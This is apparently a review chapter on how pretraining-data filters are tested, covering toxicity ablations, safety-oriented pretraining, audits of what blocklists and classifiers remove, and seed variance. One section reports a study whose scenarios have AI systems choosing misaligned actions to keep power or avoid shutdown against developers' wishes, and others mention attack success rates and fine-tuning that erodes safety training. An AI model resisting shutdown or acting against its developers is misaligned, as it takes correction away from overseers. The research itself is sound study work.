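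Without a control, a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not show that a filter worked. The model may have refused to answer, or it may have been weak in biology for other reasons. Developers can hardly train a second flagship model as a control, but they can train two smaller models, one with the filter and one without, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues did. They report the accuracies and the threshold, but they describe the model only as medium-sized and do not give the share of documents removed, so outsiders cannot compare the filter's benefit with the amount of text lost.

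O'Brien and colleagues attribute companies' silence about pretraining data to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Safety can be another reason, since a collection of the documents a weapons filter caught would be useful to the people the filter was meant to hinder. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the filtered-out documents as a precaution.

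## Ablations of filters for toxic text and harmful behaviour

Filters for toxic text, which includes insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on social groups, target how a model behaves more than what it knows. Other filters aim to make a model less willing to help with harmful requests. Researchers call such tendencies propensities. Later training adds a complication to ablations of these filters. Developers train almost every released model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, which also changes its propensities, possibly by different amounts in filtered and unfiltered models.

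### Producing toxic text and recognising it

By 2023, many developers filtered their training text for toxicity, but few had published evidence of what this did to their models. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to measure the effects of such choices. They tested a quality filter and a toxicity filter separately. The quality classifier, which Google had used for its PaLM model, favours text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The toxicity filter used the Perspective API, an online service that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Their copy of C4 had not gone through the usual bad-words filter.

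The table shows the results of the toxicity filter on C4. Longpre and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, and the third and fourth columns give the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model to detect toxic text and tested it on four datasets. The last two columns give percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

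| Documents removed | Share kept | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92.2% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
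| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Stricter filters made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Removing the least toxic documents made the models produce more toxic text and recognise it better. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers building a model for content moderation should keep toxic text in the training data, or even increase its share.

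The strictest filter more than halved toxic output on harmless prompts but lowered recognition of toxic text by only about 5%, and most of that loss came from two sets of deliberately difficult examples. On Toxigen, a dataset of subtler attacks on minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The smaller losses could be noise, because the paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by 1.9 points on one of the recognition tests. One set is for comparison with the toxicity filters and the other for comparison with the quality filters.

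The output figures look high because each prompt has 25 chances to produce something toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, 41.8% of prompts would correspond to about 2.1% of continuations, and 19.8% to about 0.9%. The Perspective API scored both the training text and the output, so any mistakes it makes affect both the filter and the test. If it wrongly scores some harmless phrases as toxic, removing them from the training text will make the model look less toxic without making it less offensive.

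Longpre and colleagues note that the loss in question answering may come from having less text to train on. They did not train a model on a random sample of the same size, but their quality filter gives a partial check. At its strictest threshold, it kept only 46% of C4, and question answering still improved by 0.7%. Any harm from having a smaller pool of distinct text was therefore smaller than the gain from better text, which may have hidden some of that harm.

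With the quality filter, toxic output on harmless prompts rose from 41.8% to between 44.0% and 46.0%, depending on the threshold. This may be partly because the classifier gives high scores to books, which are well written but contain more profanity and sexual content than most other sources. However, removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic output, to 44.3%. Since removing either end of the quality scale seemed to raise toxicity, the unfiltered model may have scored low by chance. All five comparisons use it as the baseline, and Longpre and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs.

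C4's bad-words list did almost as well as the classifier on harmless prompts. It kept 78.6% of documents and lowered toxic output to 31.8%. However, such word lists can also remove harmless text by and about minority groups.

### Adding toxic text before removing the behaviour

Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers should preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and curb its toxic output afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 with added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models with different seeds at each level.

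The amount of clean C4 text stayed constant. Adding 4chan posts raised the total from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion, so the models with those posts trained for longer.

Li, Chen and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes, without changing its parameters. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, again measured with the Perspective API.

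| Later treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
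| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

Without later treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts is more toxic on both sets than the model trained on clean text. After every treatment it is less toxic, although the difference after supervised fine-tuning is only about two points. The researchers chose the 10% share because it gave the lowest toxicity under steering, so the steering figures may be partly due to chance. The preference-training results do not depend on that choice, because every 4chan share from 5% to 20% gave lower toxicity than clean text on both sets. The benefit began to shrink at a share of around 10% to 15%.

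The explanation that Li, Chen and colleagues propose concerns how a model stores concepts. Networks appear to represent many concepts as directions in a space of internal activity. With more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, political disagreement, steering a model away from one also disturbs the other.

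They tested this on a tiny network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, where the most entangled concept must have an entanglement score of at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43. One group of concepts was highly entangled when it was rare in the training data, and became less so as the researchers added examples. In the larger models, training on 4chan posts also made toxic text slightly easier to detect from internal activity, with an average accuracy gain of about one point in a comparison of two trained models.

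If the explanation is right, detoxifying a model trained on 4chan posts should do less damage to its other abilities. The results support this when models are compared at similar levels of toxicity. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.25 on Toxigen and had a loss of 2.65 on ordinary web text. Even with strong steering, the clean model only got down to 19.82, and its loss was 2.88. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, which was higher than the clean model's at the same setting.

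Another test of resistance to attack is less convincing. With strong steering, attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points if the results are independent.

4chan is an extreme source, and its posts are easy to tell apart from the rest of C4. A toxicity filter on ordinary web text removes a wider mix, including novels, news reports and arguments in comment sections. The experiment shows that removing toxic text can make later detoxification less effective, but not how much borderline material a developer should keep.

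### Safety Pretraining, step by step

Developers can rewrite toxic text instead of removing it or leaving it as it is. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined filtering with several kinds of rewritten text in models with 1.7 billion parameters. The paper's summary reports that the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The paper's cumulative ablation shows that this drop should not be credited to filtering.

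Maini and colleagues scored pages for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. A language model and a smaller classifier each gave a score, and the researchers used the higher one to miss as little unsafe text as possible. The "raw" text in the first row came mainly from curated sources, including FineWeb-Edu, so other filters had already affected the baseline.

| Training text | Attack success rate | Change in points | What the step does |
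|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | – | – |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 | Removes text |
| + rephrased pages with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 | Adds new text |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 | Adds new text |
| + moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 | Adds new text |
| + harmfulness tags | 8.4% | −11.6 | Labels unsafe text |

Only the second row tests removal alone, and the attack success rate rises there, so filtering accounts for none of the 30.4-point fall when the steps are added in this order. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The safest pages are also fewer and less varied, and they warn that training on these pages alone risks losing factual knowledge. Training on a random selection of the same size would show whether the loss of variety explains the increase.

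The next three steps add text that was not in the pool. In the first, a language model rewrote unsafe pages with explanations and context. For example, it turned a page of lynching postcards into a parent's conversation with a child about racism. The second adds refusal dialogues based on the most harmful pages, those with scores of 4 or 5. In each dialogue, a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. The third adds moral education texts, which present the same lessons as articles. The released collection of rephrased text alone contains about 100 billion tokens.

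After these additions, the experiment no longer compares filtered with unfiltered text. The refusal dialogues train the model in almost exactly the behaviour that the test measures. The paper describes moral education as bringing the largest gain, but it has the smallest effect of the four steps that lower the rate. The rate is lowest after moral education because that step is added after the other text, so the result includes the earlier reductions.

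The last step is harder to classify. The researchers inserted a special marker into passages that their classifiers had judged unsafe, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with such text. This requires unsafe passages in the training text, so the step seems to put back some of what the filter removed. The researchers also added marked examples to the later instruction training. During generation, a search procedure can discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. The fall of 11.6 points may therefore reflect changes to pretraining, later training and text generation.

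The missing comparison is a model trained on all the raw text plus the rephrased pages, refusals and moral education. It would show whether removing the unsafe originals still helps when the training data includes better examples. Filtering could be harmful alone but useful in the full pipeline, and a cumulative ablation that tests filtering first measures only its effect alone.

### Text about AI systems

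Some researchers suspect that stories and articles about dangerous AI teach models to behave like the systems they describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using the architecture and the unfiltered pretrained model from Deep Ignorance. Their test consists of 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI system must choose between two actions. One action is misaligned but would help the system keep its power, avoid shutdown or reach some other goal against its developers' wishes.

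One model was trained on unfiltered text, and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of those in the final stage, and text repeated from the remaining documents replaced what was removed. Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% new documents written by language models. One model's new documents described AI systems that chose the misaligned action, while the other's described systems that considered that action but chose the aligned one.

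| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the new documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of scenarios and 18 on the other. Sampling error from the choice of questions is only about one point per score, so it cannot explain these differences. The paper's error bars cover variation between eight prompt wordings but not between seeds, because Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind.

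A model that chooses at random scores 50% on this test. The unfiltered model scored 45%, and the model trained with added documents about misaligned AI scored 51%, so neither shows a strong preference for harmful actions. The added documents made no difference on scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that discussion of misaligned AI makes models worse therefore comes mainly from the filtered model. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so its effect cannot be attributed specifically to removing negative discussion. Training a model without a random 9% of documents would help rule out a general effect of repeating text.

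Adding about 5 billion tokens of documents about aligned AI to pretraining worked much better than filtering out some 46 billion tokens. The first column favours the added text because the researchers generated thousands of documents for each of its scenarios. The second column is a fairer test, and the improvement there was almost as large, although the same language model wrote both sets of scenarios in the same format.

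Tice and colleagues also combined filtering with the documents about aligned AI and got a result comparable to that of the documents alone, so filtering adds little when a model has many examples of good behaviour. Adding the documents somewhat reduced other abilities. After instruction training, average accuracy on seven general tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and 45% for the one with documents about aligned AI throughout its training.

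After instruction and preference training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about aligned AI. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI had chosen that action most often before instruction and preference training, but afterwards it did so less often than the unfiltered model.

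### Why a ranking can reverse after later training

Let *B* be a model's rate of bad behaviour after pretraining and *R* the amount by which later training reduces it. The final rate is *B* − *R*. A filtered model that starts out better than an unfiltered one remains better only if

R(unfiltered) − R(filtered) < B(unfiltered) − B(filtered).

The results of Li, Chen and colleagues do not meet this condition if we treat the clean model as filtered and the model trained with 10% 4chan posts as unfiltered. On Toxigen, the unfiltered model starts 8.1 points worse, but preference training lowers its toxicity score by 22.05 points and the filtered model's by only 2.54. This 19.5-point difference reverses the ranking. An ablation that compared only the pretrained models would have measured the 8.1-point gap correctly but led a developer to choose the wrong model.

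The reduction can depend on pretraining for several reasons. A model that already represents a behaviour clearly may need only a small adjustment to avoid it. If a model rarely produces the behaviour, some methods also have fewer examples to correct. Tice and colleagues similarly suggest that, for the model trained on text about misaligned AI, early exposure made the behaviour easier for later training to target.

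The timing of exposure also seems to matter. In other experiments, Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AI only near the end of pretraining, and some of those models stayed worse after later training. A reversal in one experiment is therefore a poor reason to add harmful text in general.

Later training can also hide a difference temporarily. Maini and colleagues found that immediately after pretraining, the attack success rate was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the one with all the safety measures. After safety training, they describe every model's rate as close to zero. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems unrelated to safety, and the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, which implies that it had been about 10% rather than zero. The safety-pretrained model's rate rose only slightly.

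A study that stopped after safety training would have found little benefit from the special pretraining and missed the large differences in how well the models' safety training lasted. The right stage to test depends on who will use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers mainly cares about the version after safety training, while a developer who releases the parameters also has to consider what happens after others retrain the model.

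An apparent reversal may also come from a change of test. Pretrained models continue text, so researchers often test them with the beginning of a harmful passage, then switch to direct requests after instruction training. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other even if instruction training didn't change its ranking on either. Using the same prompts at both stages, where the models can handle them, avoids this problem.

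### Knowledge and propensities

In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering lastingly reduced dangerous knowledge but had much less consistent effects on harmful behaviour. They investigated this difference by testing models from Safety Pretraining. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and some prompt-based attacks succeeded against the filtered models.

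O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the results differ because the filters target different things. Precise knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory technique, comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never sees them cannot easily work it out. Propensities such as rudeness or willingness to comply don't require such knowledge, because a model can put together an insult from ordinary words and can learn to comply with harmful requests from examples of complying with harmless ones. The studies also differ in several other ways that could explain the results.

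Model size alone is a weak explanation for the different results. The experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Li, Chen and colleagues used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, while those in Deep Ignorance used models with 6.9 billion. But small models can also show the effect on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite another study that durably suppressed knowledge in models of up to 500 million parameters, and Rathi and Radford's token filters removed medical knowledge from models of similar size. Tice and colleagues also found that filtering changed a propensity in models with 6.9 billion parameters, at least before later training.

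Later training is a more plausible explanation for the disappointing results, which come mostly from models that had received it. Before later training, filtering reduced propensities in most of these experiments. Toxic output fell in the models of Longpre and colleagues, and the filtered model of Tice and colleagues made fewer misaligned choices. Instruction training contains many examples of doing what a user asks, so it can teach a model to comply whatever its pretraining text contained, but it contains very few facts about dual-use biology. This explanation fits the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues and gives a reason for it, since later training normally teaches the propensity but not the knowledge.

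The studies may also disagree partly because they count different things as failure. A multiple-choice biology test counts correct answers, while an attack success rate counts attempts to help. A filtered model that agreed to a dangerous request but gave useless instructions could therefore look unsafe by attack success rate and safe by its low biology score.

Longpre and colleagues measured something like both outcomes on the same models. Strict filtering halved toxic output, a propensity, but barely affected recognition on Toxigen, a kind of knowledge. These results at first seem to contradict the hypothesis, but recognising an insult does not depend on a few specialised documents, and the researchers had fine-tuned the models on labelled examples before testing them. The result suggests that whether a filter's effect lasts may depend mainly on how easily a model can learn the same thing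 from the remaining text or from later training. If so, the distinction between knowledge and propensity is only a rough guide to which filters have lasting effects.

The filters also had different targets. The target in Deep Ignorance was narrow and well documented, while harmful or toxic text has no such clear boundary. A filter that misses a varied part of that text may leave enough for a model to learn from.

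A direct test would train four models of the same size from one pool of data, with a knowledge filter, a toxicity filter, both or neither. Researchers would measure each model's knowledge and compliance separately, before and after identical safety training, and again after harmless fine-tuning. If the hypothesis is right, the knowledge filter's effect should persist at all three stages, while the toxicity filter's should shrink or reverse. Adding a version of the knowledge filter that misses a tenth of its target documents would show whether the difference comes from the kind of material or from how completely the filter removes it.

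## Audits of what filters remove

An audit examines the text that a filter keeps and removes, without training a model on either. Researchers run the filter over a sample of web pages, work out what the pages are about or who wrote them, and compare removal rates across these groups. This takes far less computing than an ablation, so one audit can cover a dozen filters. An audit can show whose text a filter tends to remove and how often the filter errs, but not how the removal affects a model.

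### C4's blocklist

C4's "bad words" list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset with and without the list and found that it removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long on average as the kept ones, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

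The researchers sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than other identity words. When the researchers read a small sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

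A classifier trained on tweets estimated which variety of English each document was in. The blocklist removed 42% of documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned.

### Seven filters on the same pages

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) extended this approach to seven filters. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent reports contain less information about harm filtering than earlier ones. They then drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot.

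To find text about vulnerable groups, the researchers used a program to detect people's names, looked them up on Wikipedia, and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people that they had built mainly from Wikidata. The database records gender, country of birth and ethnic group. They divided people into four groups by gender and by Western or "post-colonial" origin. The post-colonial category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The method misses anyone without a Wikidata entry, and any sentence about women or migrants in general.

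The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed, averaged over the samples. The first five filters target harmful text, and the last two are quality classifiers that give higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
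| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality, Reddit links | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters always remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. This is true of all five filters when Western and post-colonial people are counted together, but not when the groups are compared separately. Hatebase removed mentions of post-colonial men at a higher rate than mentions of Western women, and the Perspective API removed mentions of post-colonial women and men at the same rate. The Perspective API's rate for Western women was 0.02 points higher than for Western men, a difference of about four mentions per sample. The gap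 between Western women and Western men is much more reliable for C4's list, where it is roughly 420 mentions per sample.

Part of the gap reflects the subject matter of the sentences. In the removed sentences about Western women, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer who wants to remove pornography may accept this, but the filter still changes how the training text represents women.

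Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions. Their share was 21.2% after C4's list and 24.7% after the Reddit-based quality classifier, so the imbalance in the pool is much larger than any change the filters made. These shares, calculated from the paper's averages, may understate the effect of C4's list in practice, because the researchers removed single sentences, while C4's filtering removes the whole page.

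The filters only partly overlapped in what they flagged as harmful. C4's list mostly matched sexual words. Hatebase mostly matched terms related to race and gender, but its five most frequent matches included "married to", which would also match ordinary biographies. Of the classifiers, the Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that the Perspective API flagged, but only 35.8% of those that Dolma's classifier flagged. An ablation of one toxicity filter is therefore weak evidence about the effect of another.

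The Reddit-based quality classifier kept 69.3% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged but only 55% of all sentences, which raised the share of flagged sentences by about a quarter. This agrees with the small rise in toxic output that Longpre and colleagues measured after quality filtering.

A follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, reports far larger disparities. C4's list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The researchers say they calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates for the web. That description of the sample is itself doubtful, because it implies that the four filters' rates for any group add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender people they add up to 77%. The figures support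 the direction of the difference, but not an estimate of how much text about each group a developer would lose.

### Dialect, and how far to trust the labels

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. They ran the filters on equal numbers of web documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language or White Mainstream English with at least 80% probability. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores on average to the documents labelled African American Language.

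They also checked the labels, which few audits do. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read C4 documents that the classifier had labelled African American. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the documents without such features were lists of search terms and artists' names. A filter that rejects these lists would look biased against the dialect even if it were fair to text written in it. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so their 42% is open to the same doubt.

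Length is another possible explanation. The African American texts in the comparison were about a third shorter than the others, and *AboutMe* found that almost all the model-based filters it tested gave higher scores to longer pages. The disparity may well be real, but its size is unknown. Running the filters on the same content written in both dialects would give a better estimate.

Two of the three filters that did not favour White Mainstream English in the tests by Deas and colleagues had Wikipedia in their reference text. This counts against a common explanation, that filters favour this dialect because they use Wikipedia as the model of good writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, argues that such filters mainly preserve Standard American English in a neutral third person. Topic may explain why those two filters differed.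 In *AboutMe*, a classifier trained on Wikipedia favoured pages about music, and rappers' names were common in the documents labelled African American.

Documents with this label made up 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a share about one-thirtieth as large. Because they were already very rare in FineWeb, dropping the educational filter would still leave a model with little text in the dialect.

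### Topic, region and style

Quality filters remove pages on some subjects far more often than others. Among the 10.3 million websites in *AboutMe*, the Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from one group of fashion sites and 19% from legal sites. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 31% of home inspectors' pages when it was set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages.

Filters meant to keep English text removed English pages at different rates depending on the region they were associated with. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although every page had already passed another English detector. Many Asian sites were product catalogues, which scored low regardless of region. But in a regression that held topic and length constant, every language detector still gave Asia the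 lowest scores. Some pages mixed English with another language, and the detectors misclassified names of products and places as foreign text.

Two quality classifiers can also change a topic's share of the data in opposite directions. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), pages about food made up similar shares of Romanian and English text before filtering. The Romanian classifier increased their share, and the English one reduced it.

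All these comparisons are between different pages, which differ in more than one way. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, instead changed the style of each page and tried to keep its content the same. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The average score rose from 1.19 for the originals to 1.49 for the rewrites, and it rose in all 26 subject areas. About 6% of documents (7% according to the abstract) were rejected at the usual threshold of 3 before the rewrite and accepted after it.

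The effect is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. It suggests that the classifier gives higher scores for an encyclopedic style as well as for educational content. Some of the rise may be justified, since a rewrite can also make a messy page clearer.

### When most removals are harmless

Human readers often disagree with harm filters. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to weigh the harm of keeping each of 500 sentences against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a description of how doctors examine warts. The sample deliberately overrepresented sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not the error rate on ordinary web text. The students also sometimes disagreed with each other.

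A filter is less precise when its target is rare, which affects what an ablation measures. In a hypothetical pool of a million documents, 1% are harmful. If a filter removes 98% of the harmful documents and 5% of the harmless ones, about 83% of the documents it removes are harmless.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 9,800 | 49,500 | 59,300 |
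| Kept | 200 | 940,500 | 940,700 |

Harmless documents make up 83% of what the filter removes, so an ablation of this filter mainly tests the loss of harmless text. The harmless documents that a filter removes tend to resemble the harmful ones. Suppose the harmful documents are about dangerous biology, the pool also holds 100,000 harmless biology pages, and the filter removes 40,000 of them. The model then loses 40% of the harmless biology pages and about 1% of other harmless text. By contrast, a 5% loss of harmless text spread evenly over all subjects would probably make little difference.

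Suppose further that the unfiltered model scores 50% on a test of dangerous biology and the filtered model scores 40%. The ten-point drop could come from losing the harmful documents or the harmless ones. A third model, trained without the 49,500 harmless documents but with the 9,800 harmful ones, would separate the two effects. If it scored 42%, the loss of harmless text alone would account for eight of the ten points. If it scored 49%, that loss would account for only one point, and the filter would be working largely as intended.

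Removing biology pages at random is a weaker control here. The filter removed 49,800 of the 110,000 biology pages, and removing that many at random would also remove about 4,500 of the harmful ones. The better control requires sorting the removed documents into harmful and harmless. Experts could label a sample and train a stricter classifier on it to sort the rest. The second filter stage in Deep Ignorance did something similar when it returned pages that the blocklist had flagged.

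An audit can estimate this filter's precision from a few hundred labelled removals. With 400, the 95% confidence interval would extend about four percentage points either side of the estimate. Recall is much harder to measure because only about one in 4,700 kept documents is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 kept documents would probably contain none, so a filter that misses 2% of the harmful documents could look perfect.

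### From audit to ablation

Dodge and colleagues write that removing text by and about minorities will make models perform poorly on such text. They trained no models to test this, but they published C4 both with and without the blocklist, so others can. Standard benchmarks would probably not detect the effects of removing the kinds of text the audit identified, such as text about same-sex relationships or in African American English. Language-modeling loss on transcripts of recorded conversations between African American speakers would be more informative, and measuring it would not require the unreliable dialect classifier. Testing models on questions about medicine and law would show whether filtering also hurt their performance on harmless subjects.

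Before running a leave-one-out ablation, developers can audit the filters to see how much text only the dropped filter removes. In the samples of Stranisci and Hardmeier, profanity-check caught all but about 46 of the 459 sentences that the Perspective API flagged. Dropping the Perspective API from a pipeline that uses both would restore at most those 46 sentences, far too few to change a model's scores measurably. Dropping Dolma's classifier from a pipeline that also uses profanity-check would restore about 1,700. If either ablation showed a large change, chance or some other difference between the runs would be a more likely cause than the restored text.

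## Small runs, random variation and estimates without retraining

Most filter ablations use small models and train one per condition. A difference between two such models may come from the filter, from chance, or from something peculiar to small models or their training settings. Repeating the runs helps rule out chance, but each repetition takes as much compute as the original experiment.

### Five sources of variation

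Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. The standard deviation of the models' scores was 0.21 points on HellaSwag and 0.80 on ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across eight seeds, and that much of the variation remained when the order of the data was fixed.

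Changing either the initial weights or the data order seems to be enough to produce most of the variation in loss between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, they would have combined to about 0.0105. These figures are rough because each group had only five models.

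Two models can also differ because they trained on different samples of documents from the same filtered text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model that was 90% trained and finished its training three times, each on a separate set of documents. Accuracy on ARC Easy was 75.1, 73.9 and 73.8, while the average over ten tests ranged only from 55.5 to 55.7. The three versions shared most of their training, so completely separate runs would probably differ more.

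Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's ARC Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points across its final 30 checkpoints. Stopping training slightly earlier could have noticeably changed the reported score.

The choice of test questions also adds random variation, which the usual standard error may understate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that many tests include several questions about the same passage, so the answers are not independent. On the reading test DROP, accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

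Finally, the prompt format can determine whether a test detects a filter's effect. The 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 25.9%, close to guessing, on the standard version of MMLU, in which the model picks a letter from four listed options. The same models averaged 37.5% on a cloze version, which, like the one in Deep Ignorance, never shows the options together. A larger model from the same study scored near chance on the standard version until about 800 billion training tokens, when its score suddenly jumped. An ablation that stopped before the jump would find no effect of any filter on standard MMLU, so Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze version for ablations.

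### What an error bar includes

Researchers can calculate an error bar from a single model's answers or from several training runs, and the two cover different things.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | In an error bar from test questions? | In an error bar from repeated seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Train again with another seed | No | Yes |
| Sample of documents | Train on another sample from the same text | No | Only if each run draws a new sample |
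| Checkpoint | Score several late checkpoints | No | Yes |
| Test questions | Use one model's answers | Yes | No |
| Prompt format | Score the model again with other prompts | No | No |

Madaan and colleagues observe that variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% interval from test questions. But they compare one standard deviation across seeds with the half-width of that interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the half-width by 1.96 puts both on the same scale.

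| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MMLU, standard | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

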